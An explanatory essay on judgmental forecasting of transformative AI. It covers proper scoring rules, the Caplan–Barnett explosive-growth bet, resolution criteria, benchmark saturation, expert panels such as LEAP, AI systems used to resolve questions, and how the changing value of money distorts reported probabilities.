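# How to forecast AI questions whose resolution depends on transformative change itself

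## What goes wrong when a forecast is about the transformation of the world?

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events and later checking them against what happened. People use it when there is too little data for a statistical model, which is often the case with artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI forecasts are ordinary, such as the probability that a system will pass a certain test by December. Others concern transformative change, meaning change large enough to alter the measures, institutions or value of money that forecasting relies on. Researchers developed the usual scoring methods on forecasts of rain, oil prices and changes of government, which did not involve change of that kind.

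### Questions, tournaments and markets

A forecasting question is about the future and has a stated deadline and rules for deciding the answer. These are needed because vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and that forecasters who appear to be wrong can always say the event nearly happened or will still happen.

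A question's resolution criteria are the rules for deciding its answer, and to "resolve" the question is to declare its answer under those rules. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores the forecasts of thousands of people, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract because two careful readers should agree on what would count as Yes. Sometimes the administrators cannot declare either Yes or No. They resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Nobody gets a score in either case.

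In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a well-known one from 2011 to 2013, in which five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions, from the price of Brent crude to leadership turnover in Zimbabwe. One of the five, the Good Judgment Project, put the top 2 percent of its forecasters into elite teams each year. These were the first superforecasters, and the word now covers anyone who ranked among the most accurate in earlier tournaments.

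In a prediction market, participants trade shares that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30 percent. Metaculus users enter probabilities directly instead of trading, and the platform combines these probabilities and scores each user by formula.

### Why an honest probability earns the best score

The scoring formula matters more than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster earns as many points as the probability she gave to whatever happened, so she gets 0.9 points if she put 90 percent on snow and it snows. Zhang and Ding show in *Scoring Rules* that this formula rewards exaggeration. If she believes that snow has a 60 percent chance, she can expect 0.52 points from reporting 60 percent and 0.60 points from reporting 100 percent.

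Under a proper scoring rule she has no such temptation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

Two strictly proper scoring rules are widely used. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not push forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system" (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). His original version adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, while the single-term version runs from 0 to 1. The logarithmic score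 is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is perfect, and large negative numbers are bad. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the public tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

A forecaster who believes an event has a 20 percent chance can report that figure or a different one. The two right-hand columns weight her possible scores by her own probabilities, 0.2 for Yes and 0.8 for No.

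| She reports | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | minus infinity |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 | −0.54 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.59 |

Honest reporting gets the best expected score in both columns, and a line of algebra shows that this is always true of the Brier score. If a forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on her report, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

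The Brier and logarithmic rules score rare events differently. If something happens to which one person gave a 1 percent chance and another gave 0.1 percent, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. For events that most people think very unlikely, as many think explosive economic growth is, the choice of rule therefore determines how heavily a forecaster is penalized for being far too sure.

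### A question about explosive growth

The economist Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* sets out the terms of his 2023 wager with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, which make a good test case. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, real gross world product (everything the world's economies produce in a year, adjusted for inflation) exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak in any single year. Otherwise Caplan wins. Forecasters can predict the outcome on Metaculus under the title *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, which I'll call the growth question.

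Growth of 30 percent in a single year is a very high bar. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecast world growth of 3.0 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, and in October the IMF raised the 2026 figure to 3.1 percent, as ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported. At 3.1 percent a year, the world economy would take between eight and nine years to grow by 30 percent. Barnett thinks it could do so in one because people can copy software cheaply, so a workforce of AI systems could multiply far faster than a human population and speed up its own improvement. Caplan expects bottlenecks in resources, distribution and above all politics, since getting building permits can take a decade. The stakes are 500 dollars against 2,000, so Barnett breaks even at a probability of 20 percent, as the table shows.

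AI is the reason for the bet, but the criteria don't mention it. Growth from any cause would count, so nobody has to argue about what caused it. The bet would resolve No if growth continued at 3 percent, but also if AI caused a collapse.

### What the scoring takes for granted

The demonstration that honesty pays, and the further step from good scores to trustworthy forecasters, rest on five assumptions that forecasters on oil prices rarely need to think about:

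1. The answer will be known.
2. The yardstick keeps its meaning.
3. The reward keeps its value.
4. The forecast does not affect the event.
5. Enough similar questions resolve to reveal who has skill.

The growth question puts every one of them in doubt, and mostly in the futures where the answer is Yes.

The first problem is that the question may resolve very late or never. Delay alone does damage because, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reciprocal Scoring*, it is hard to evaluate and reward accurate forecasts when the correct answers may be decades away. If the delay is the same for Yes and No, the incentive to report honestly gets weaker, but an honest forecast still has the best expected score. It is worse when one answer is more likely than the other to go unscored. Suppose our forecaster, who gives Yes a 20 percent chance, thinks an economy growing at 30 percent would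 disrupt statistical offices so badly that administrators would annul the question in half of the futures where that growth happened. She then expects a scored Yes with probability 0.1, a scored No with probability 0.8 and no score with probability 0.1. Although the Brier score is still proper, her best report is now 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 11 percent, which is roughly half of what she believes.

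A measure could also keep its name while the way it is calculated changes. Metaculus lists among the usual unstated assumptions of a question that a data source will keep its methodology. To calculate real gross world product, statisticians must value goods at market prices, compare those prices across years and attribute the output to countries. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a market on the site Manifold with an earlier deadline of 2035, defines its measure as the combined gross national product of all countries, which would exclude output that belongs to no country. People with money at stake have written terms to deal with such problems. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a later wager that counts world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", in case autonomous AI systems build large amounts of stuff in outer space that no human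 buys or sells. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager on American output per head between the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others. It counts only human beings as part of the population, whatever official statistics may come to include.

If official statistics would record half of all real take-offs as ordinary years, our forecaster should report 10 percent. That is an honest forecast of the statistic, but a reader who takes it as her probability of a real take-off will underestimate that probability by half. Better resolution criteria can close part of this gap, and bettors have tried several.

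A forecast can also be skewed when a dollar, or a point on a leaderboard, matters more to the forecaster in one future than in another. Economists call this the state-dependent value of money. Caplan and Barnett set their stakes in shares of the S&P 500 index because, if Barnett is right, 2,000 of today's dollars "will be a trivial sum in 2043". A forecaster for whom rewards count half as much after a take-off faces the same calculation as under lopsided annulment, and again does best by reporting 11 percent.

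A forecast about transformative change can be performative, meaning that it influences the outcome it predicts. Publishing a weather forecast doesn't change whether it rains, but economic growth depends on people who read forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that optimistic AI forecasts attract funding and talent and so may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. A forecast of fast growth can also make that growth less likely. Barnett expects fast growth "unless we coordinate to deliberately slow" it, and a widely believed forecast of 30 percent growth could prompt that coordination. The score of a performative forecast therefore reflects its influence as well as the forecaster's foresight.

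The last assumption concerns track records. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right, so tournament organisers need many resolved questions of a similar kind to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. Sarma and colleagues note that there are no resolved forecasts about the arrival of AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. Resolving the growth question would not settle much by itself either. If one forecaster says 20 percent and a sceptic says 2 percent, a No in 2043 would favour the sceptic by only about 1.2 to 1, because the sceptic gave that result a probability of 0.98 and the other forecaster gave it 0.80. A Yes would favour the less sceptical forecaster by 10 to 1, but the take-off would already have happened, too late for that evidence to help anyone decide whose forecast of it to trust.

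Past frequencies, the forecaster's usual fallback, have the same problem. Brier gave an example of ten daily forecasts in which three of the days were rainy. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another would have scored best by giving a 30 percent chance of rain every time. Since he could not know that figure in advance, Brier advised him to estimate it from the climate record. This works while the climate is stable, but fails after a regime change, a lasting shift in the process that produces the data. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, openly accepted that past frequencies were against him in his bet with Caplan, which he wins if world output at least quadruples or at least halves by the end of 2044. He believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period of human history. Caplan thinks AI will take effect slowly, like electricity or the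 internet, so he considers the record still relevant. Because they disagree about its relevance, the record cannot settle their disagreement.

### Hard questions, distant questions and this one

The problem with the growth question is separate from how hard it is to predict. A coin toss is hard to predict but trivial to score. An eclipse a century from now is distant, but astronomers can time it closely, and it will not interfere with their clocks. A useful test is to imagine that the event has happened and ask whether the people who must measure it, pay out on it and compare the forecasters could work just as they would if it had not. They could after the coin toss or the eclipse, but there is real doubt that they could after 30 percent world growth, because the growth itself could disrupt their work.

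This dependence is a matter of degree. If the threshold were 5 percent, a Yes would leave statistical offices and currencies much as they are, and the question would be an ordinary long-range one. The higher the threshold, the more a Yes would disrupt the statistical offices and currencies needed to measure it.

Forecasters often try to make a question of this kind more manageable by using conditional forecasts to split it up. A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens, such as explosive growth of 30 percent if human-level AI exists. Splitting the question reveals disagreements that are hidden in a single number. For example, two people may both put the chance of explosive growth at 20 percent, and both think it would be only 2 percent without human-level AI. But one may give human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the deadline and explosive growth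 a 38 percent chance if it does, while the other puts those chances at 25 percent and 74 percent.

A conditional question becomes void, and nobody gets a score, if its condition does not occur. Since January 2020, forecasters on Metaculus have been answering *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), which is about whether growth will reach at least 30 percent in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. It is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2100. Any scores it produces will therefore come from a world that already has human-level AI, the technology most likely to disrupt both the statistics used to resolve the question and the value of any prize for forecasting it well.

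## How can a question still be resolved after the change it asks about?

Someone has to decide that human-level AI has arrived before the question on growth after it can be scored. Question writers have based such decisions on lists of abilities, benchmark scores, economic statistics, and the judgment of named people, expert panels and, more recently, AI systems. Most of these methods have already had problems in years without transformative change.

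### Lists of abilities

Two Metaculus questions define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can across the board, by listing tests that a single system must pass. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier list:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90 percent on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with some knowledge of the world;
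- match a 75th-percentile student on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and explore all its rooms, from less than 100 hours of play.

Frontier models score near the maximum on the Winograd item, according to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), so it no longer distinguishes between them. A system could far exceed the score the SAT item requires and still fail its condition on training data, because developers train models on much of the public web, which includes many SAT papers.

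The AGI question's Loebner item refers to the Loebner Prize, which staged a Turing test every year from the early 1990s. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The prize set aside 25,000 dollars for the first program that its judges could not tell from a person, but nobody ever won that award. In 2019 the organisers dropped the human competitors and let the public judge, and by 2020 the contest was reportedly defunct. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) still opened for forecasts in September 2021. Five people took part, their median was July 2031, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. The AGI question can still be resolved because it needs only a test "of the type" that would win. That question links to Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which in 2024 was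 closed at 60 percent but not yet resolved.

Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies an earlier wording of the harder list. A single system must pass as human for two hours, in a conversation that can include images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it. The same system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent. It must average 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and solve 90 percent of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS collection on the first attempt.

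The MMLU item used to require at least 75 percent in every subject as well as a minimum average score. By March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, it required only the average, and the link for the car kit led to an archived page. Dropping the per-subject minimum makes the question easier to resolve as Yes, so anyone who forecast under the old wording and missed the edit now has a prediction on a slightly different question.

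Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. After 10 November, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an estimate of 15 April 2030 for the harder list, about three years earlier than the October 2025 estimate of June 2033. The estimate for the easier list changed little, from 17 October 2027 in Anthony's question in October 2025 to 3 September 2027 when Metaculus listed it about a year later. This is plausibly because resolving the easier list now depends mostly on somebody staging and certifying the right Turing test, which progress in AI does little to speed up.

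A system has to pass every item on these lists, so the least convenient test sets the resolution date, even if nobody cares to run it. To allow for this, the harder list's wording on Manifold lets the question resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. That keeps the question resolvable, but also makes it partly a forecast of what three people will decide.

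Even if someone runs a test, there is room for judgement about whether it counts. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a version with a warm-up and no time limit, which GPT-4-Turbo, an old model by then, failed. Earlier studies with other rules had reported passes. The Metaculus criteria require a test that the administrators consider "well-designed", and two careful administrators could well disagree about which of these designs qualifies.

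### Benchmarks that fill up or change

Even a machine-produced benchmark score can become a poor basis for resolving a question, because systems can approach the maximum score. Metaculus forecasters expect the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, to reach 96.5 percent before 2027, which would leave little room to measure further improvement. Its makers have moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which *Agentic Cognitive Depth* says measures different abilities from the first two versions. A question about "the ARC-AGI score in 2030" would therefore be ambiguous unless it named a version, and a question that named one might depend on a test that nobody runs any more. Scores can also be too high. The same paper points to coding benchmarks whose checks accept incorrect fixes, so a stricter check could later show that a system had not met a threshold it seemed to have passed.

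METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI systems on a scale with no maximum. It grades software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and a system's 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that asked when a system would reach eight hours on this measure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so people who answered before and after that report had seen different records.

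Even an open-ended scale is measured with a finite set of tasks. To show 80 percent success on eight-hour tasks, evaluators need many such tasks and experts willing to spend a day on each. Suppose the longest task in the set takes 16 hours and a new system solves almost all of them. Its horizon might be 20 hours or 2,000, but the evaluator could report only that it is at least 16. If the evaluator adds harder tasks, the estimate for the same system may change even though its abilities have not.

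Question writers can deal with most of these problems in advance through the resolution criteria. The criteria can specify the version of the task set and the success rate, accept a lower bound that clears the threshold, and require that some older systems be tested on any new task set so that the two scales can be linked. They should also name a backup evaluator in case the first one stops testing. These measures don't help with abilities the tasks leave out. For example, a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence about how well an AI would do at nursing or diplomacy.

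Ordinary statistics get revised too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and showed them a current figure of 2 percent. A later version of the paper behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. The experts' median forecast of 18 percent was nine times the original figure but only a little over four times the new midpoint. A question about growth relative to today could therefore have resolved differently because of a revision to a working paper.

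### What 30 percent growth means when prices collapse

Economic thresholds are attractive because they don't depend on what anyone means by intelligence. The growth question uses one, but its 30 percent threshold is less definite than it looks, because "real" growth depends on which prices statisticians use.

Suppose an economy spends 90 dollars on haircuts and 10 on computing. The next year it produces ten times as much computing at a tenth of the price, and haircuts don't change. Total spending is still 100 dollars. At last year's prices, output has grown 90 percent, from 100 to 190 dollars. At the new prices, it has grown about 10 percent, from 91 to 100. US statisticians take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives growth of 44 percent here. This economy clears the threshold at the old prices and by the geometric mean, but misses it at the new prices. The choice of method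 matters little in normal years, because relative prices move slowly, and matters most when one product becomes very cheap very fast. Barnett expects this to happen to machine labour.

Free services barely register in total output, and a product that did not exist last year has no earlier price. Output per person also depends on who counts as a person. Metaculus has two questions on world output per person five years after AGI, one counting only biological humans and the other also counting "digital humans". A writer in 2015 would probably not have thought to specify which kind of human to count. The medians were $25,700 and $23,800 respectively, from 18 and 17 forecasters, which is too few to read much into the gap.

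One alternative is to ask about a physical quantity such as energy use, which can be measured without a price index. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a discussion of forecasts by the group Samotsvety, mentions a question by Barnett on when world energy use will first exceed 130 percent of its level in every earlier year. Such a question could miss a radical change in the economy if energy were also used more efficiently. The same discussion includes the objection that economic effects will probably lag behind the most advanced capabilities, so a growth or energy threshold may be a late indicator of the change.

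A threshold in dollars can also be met without transformation. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate 100 billion dollars, and objects that narrow technologies such as the iPhone earn billions without being generally intelligent. The Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, instead compares a technology's overall effect with that of credit cards, electricity, agriculture or the rise of humans. It can capture changes that no price index would, but only if someone is still there to make the comparison.

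### Declarations and named judges

A question about what someone says is much easier to settle than a question about what is true. Metaculus had a question on whether, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, OpenAI would claim it was AGI, and resolved it No. Another forecasting question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. An administrator could settle that by searching for a quotation, even if the world had changed greatly. But a No might mean that AGI doesn't exist, that Bostrom has stopped giving interviews, or that he now prefers another word. A company's declaration is worse evidence because the company can have a financial stake in it. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

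When a named person decides how a question resolves, forecasters start predicting that person's judgment. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* followed a bet between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the two of them decided how it resolved. Yudkowsky had written of the technical capability existing by the end of the year, so traders debated whether he would interpret his own wording to include a model that solved the 2025 problems after the contest.

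The person meant to resolve a question may also disappear. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* described AGI as AI that can learn and perform any intellectual task a human can, but gave no test for it. Its creator, who was supposed to decide, deleted the account. Traders then disputed which criteria should replace the creator's judgement. One reading was an AI that could do a remote worker's job. In a later copy of the Manifold discussion, a trader defended an hours-long Turing test with an AI expert as interrogator and people with science PhDs as the human competitors, partly because a prominent market already used it. That market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, had a note saying its criteria were still in draft and might change. So traders were negotiating over a replacement that was itself unfinished, and they all held positions that would gain or lose value depending on the choice. Naming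 a successor to the creator in the question would have prevented most of this.

### Letting a panel decide

Panel resolution settles a question by the later judgement of selected people, which spreads the risk over more than one judge. The largest current example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and planned to run for three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy), as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer a monthly survey, give written reasons, and on many questions state a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

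Many LEAP questions resolve using published data, but some resolve by the panel's own judgment. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23 percent. The white paper first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and the team corrected the wording after readers objected.

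The difference is larger than it sounds. A forecaster might give rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and expect 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. If the organisers score by squared error, her best answer is the probability-weighted average of those two vote shares, 24 percent. If they score by absolute error, it is the median, 10 percent. Neither answer is her 20 percent probability of rapid progress, which is what a reader wants to know. At least one panellist said afterwards that he had misread the question. The institute argued in its defence that a panel's verdict can be checked in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress "really" was. It also argued that even a stubborn panellist can usefully forecast what his peers will say. Both points are reasonable, and they support asking for the probability of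 rapid progress and the expected vote as two separate numbers.

A question in the spring 2026 survey has a clearer structure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

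This wording fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the bar doesn't rise as professionals get better tools. But it doesn't fix the price of labour. If AI drove wages down, the cost limit would fall with them, and a system could meet the definition one year and fail it the next. The word "every" has the same weakness as the ability lists, since a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the answer. But panellists can use common sense about such an exception, which a fixed test wouldn't allow.

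Panel resolution works only if there is still a panel when the question resolves. The question runs to 2100, but the plan covered only three years of surveys, so a verdict in 2050 would need new panellists, and whoever picks them would have some influence over the answer. Panellists also forecast the result of a vote they may later take part in, which gives each of them a small reason to vote for the outcome they predicted. In a panel of hundreds, this matters little unless the vote is close.

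Some forecasters have proposed a standing resolution council for smaller groups and platforms that have no panel of their own. Question writers could specify "the council's best estimate" of a quantity that nobody publishes, such as the Chinese government's spending on training AI. This could settle many questions that would otherwise need pages of criteria. The council would keep a public record of its verdicts. It would be less useful where the facts stay hidden after the event. For example, in ten years its members may know no more than today's forecasters about how much risk of extinction a particular training run carried.

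Panels can also help write questions. The LEAP team asked people to list the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. *Introducing LEAP* explains that the team then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey.

### How far a definition can move the date

The wording of a question matters because different definitions can produce very different forecasts. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers and described the end point in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 2047, the date in the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than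 people, and the median was 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore come no later than the date for tasks, but the median answer for occupations was 69 years later. Perhaps respondents pictured separate demonstrations when they read "task", and hospitals and courtrooms when they read "occupation". A report that gave only one of the medians would make opinion look much more settled than it was.

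The 2026 LEAP survey has a later date, and it needs similar care. Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for the panel's agreement that AGI exists, and 2047 for superforecasters. Those dates assume that the agreement comes before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80 percent. An expert who holds both views thinks there is only a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050. To reach an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to be 62.5 percent, which is halfway between the 50 percent mark in 2050 and the 75 percent mark in 2065. That puts the even-odds date at about 2057. (This is approximate, because medians of different questions need not belong to the same person.)

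Even the institute's post gives two definitions. The main text sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote to the same question refers to beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Anyone who quotes the 2050 figure should say which version the panellists answered.

### AI systems as resolvers

Checking thousands of outcomes by hand is slow, and AI systems now do some of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured how well these systems do it in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their company, FutureSearch, generated 1,499 questions on subjects such as court cases, regulation and hurricanes, most of them due to resolve by the end of 2025. Three AI agents with web access then resolved each question, and a fourth, built on a different model, decided the answer when they disagreed.

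To check the automated answers, an expert forecaster resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and found four errors. In two cases the answer was wrong, one a Yes that should have been No and the other the reverse. In the other two, the resolver answered Yes or No when it should have annulled the question. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent (range 1.6 to 9.8 percent). The expert needed 13 minutes per question, so automation saves a lot of time over 1,499 questions, and an error rate of that size is tolerable for ordinary questions.

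The errors are less reassuring for questions about transformation. Only three of the 100 questions needed annulment, and the system caught one. All three lacked the required data, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. The three main agents would have annulled none of the 100, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. An economic take-off might disrupt statistical offices more than a shutdown does, and this resolver did worst when the required data were missing. Three cases are far too few to establish a rate, though, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may be more careful.

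Small error rates matter more when the event is rare. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening and a resolver wrongly declares Yes in 1 percent of cases where the answer is No, about half of all Yes resolutions will be false. There is also a conflict of interest when the question is whether a company's model amounts to AGI and the resolver runs on that model or a competitor's. For such questions, an AI system should gather documents and flag disagreements between sources, and people should make the decision.

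### Rewriting the growth question

The Caplan–Barnett terms fit in a sentence, which suits two people who trust each other. A version that strangers could still resolve after a take-off might run like this:

1. **Measure.** The answer is Yes if real gross world product in any calendar year up to 2042 exceeds 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. Growth is the geometric mean of growth at old prices and growth at new prices. All final output counts, whoever or whatever buys it.
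2. **Sources.** The IMF's figures decide, as they stand on 31 December 2044, because nobody can have measured 2042 by 1 January 2043. If the IMF has stopped publishing them, the World Bank's decide. If neither series exists, or neither follows the measure above closely enough to settle the answer, the question goes to a panel.
3. **Panel.** Seven named people, each with a named deputy and none with a stake in the result, submit their own estimates of growth in the disputed year. The median estimate decides, so that one extreme member cannot.
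4. **Annulment.** Administrators annul the question only if fewer than four members or deputies have replied by the end of 2045. Uncertainty about the estimate is not a ground for annulment.
5. **Second forecast.** Forecasters also state, unscored, how likely they think 30 percent growth is in fact, whatever the official answer turns out to be.

The annulment rule does the most to protect the incentive to be honest. If *p* is the forecaster's belief in Yes, *s* the chance that a true Yes gets a score and *t* the chance that a true No does, her best report under a proper scoring rule is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*t*). This is the same as multiplying the odds she believes by *s*/*t*. Random annulment therefore doesn't distort her report, because *s* and *t* are equal.

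The table continues the earlier example of the forecaster who gives 30 percent growth a 20 percent chance and expects usable official figures to be missing in half of the futures where it happens. She now also expects them to be missing in 2 percent of the other futures.

| If the official figures fail | Chance of a scored Yes | Chance of a scored No | Her best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annul | 0.100 | 0.784 | 11% |
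| Resolve No | 0.100 | 0.900 | 10% |
| Resolve Yes | 0.216 | 0.784 | 22% |
| A panel answers correctly 80% of the time and otherwise annuls | 0.180 | 0.797 | 18% |
| A panel always answers and is wrong 10% of the time | 0.192 | 0.808 | 19% |

Resolving Yes by default brings her best report about as close to her belief as the panel that sometimes annuls does, but only because she thinks statistics rarely fail without a take-off. A war or an economic collapse could also shut the statistical offices. If that happened in 10 percent of the futures where the answer is No, her best report under the Yes default would be 28 percent. The panels are less sensitive to such assumptions. On these figures, a panel that always answers but is sometimes wrong distorts her forecast slightly less than one that is never wrong but gives no verdict in a fifth of cases. This is why the fourth rule requires members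 to give an estimate even when they are unsure.

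## Can forecasters be paid for foreseeing a world in which money has lost or changed its value?

Even if the panel in the rewritten growth question scores every forecast correctly, a forecaster paid for accuracy still has a reason to report a probability other than the one she believes. She would receive the reward for a correct Yes in a transformed world, where she might have little use for it or might badly need it.

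### How far the reward bends the forecast

Say the organisers pay her one dollar minus her Brier score. She believes Yes has probability *p*, and a dollar is worth *k* times as much to her after a Yes as after a No. If she reports *r*, her expected loss is

*pk*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*².

The loss is smallest where *pk*(1 − *r*) equals (1 − *p*)*r*, so her best report is

*r* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

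As with lopsided annulment, she reports the odds she believes multiplied by a factor, here *k*. This holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, because weighting the Yes payments by *k* affects her choice just as changing her belief from *p* to *r* would, and a forecaster who believes *r* does best by reporting *r*.

| Value of a dollar after Yes (*k*) | Best report if she believes 2% | If she believes 20% | If she believes 80% |
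|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 33% | 89% |
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 11% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 29% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row applies to human extinction. A forecaster who thinks extinction is 80 percent likely does best by reporting zero, because she can be paid only if the question resolves No.

Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to what they already spend. Under that assumption, a forecaster who becomes ten times richer has a *k* of 0.1. One year of 30 percent growth, evenly shared, would lower *k* only to 0.77 and her report to 16 percent. Nine such years would make her more than ten times richer and lower her report to about 2.3 percent. Her report therefore depends a good deal on whether the organisers pay soon after the event or wait for a distant deadline.

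*k* can also be above one. If AI takes over her job and the gains go to shareholders, she will need the prize more after a take-off than she does now. Two forecasters with identical beliefs but different savings should then report different numbers, and the average of their reports won't equal the average of their beliefs.

The distortion also affects questions that are only correlated with transformation. Suppose the chance of a transformed world is 50 percent if a question about energy use resolves Yes and 10 percent if it resolves No, and that a dollar in that world is worth a tenth of its ordinary value. A dollar is then worth 0.55 on average after a Yes and 0.91 after a No, so *k* is about 0.6. A forecaster who believes the chance of a Yes is 20 percent should report 13 percent.

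If the organisers knew *k*, they could correct for it, but they usually don't. A report of 2.4 percent could come from a belief of 20 percent and a *k* of 0.1, a belief of 4.8 percent and a *k* of 0.5, or a belief of 2.4 percent held by someone who doesn't care which world she is paid in. Setting the stakes in shares, as Caplan and Barnett did, helps if share prices rise in step with the winner's spending. Under the inverse-proportion assumption, the rise in share prices then exactly offsets the fall in the value of an extra dollar. If that value falls with the square of spending, which is also a common assumption, a winner who is ten times richer still has a *k* of 0.1.

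### Small payments, lottery tickets and insurance

A related problem is that people are usually averse to risk, so their bets reflect that aversion as well as their beliefs. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that this stops mattering when the stakes are small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the expert's fortune, excluding the payment for the forecast, must also be independent of the event. Small stakes alone are not enough because, in the formula, cutting the prize from a thousand dollars to a cent leaves *k* unchanged. Almost everybody's fortune depends on whether the world economy takes off, so the growth question violates the independence condition about as badly as a question can.

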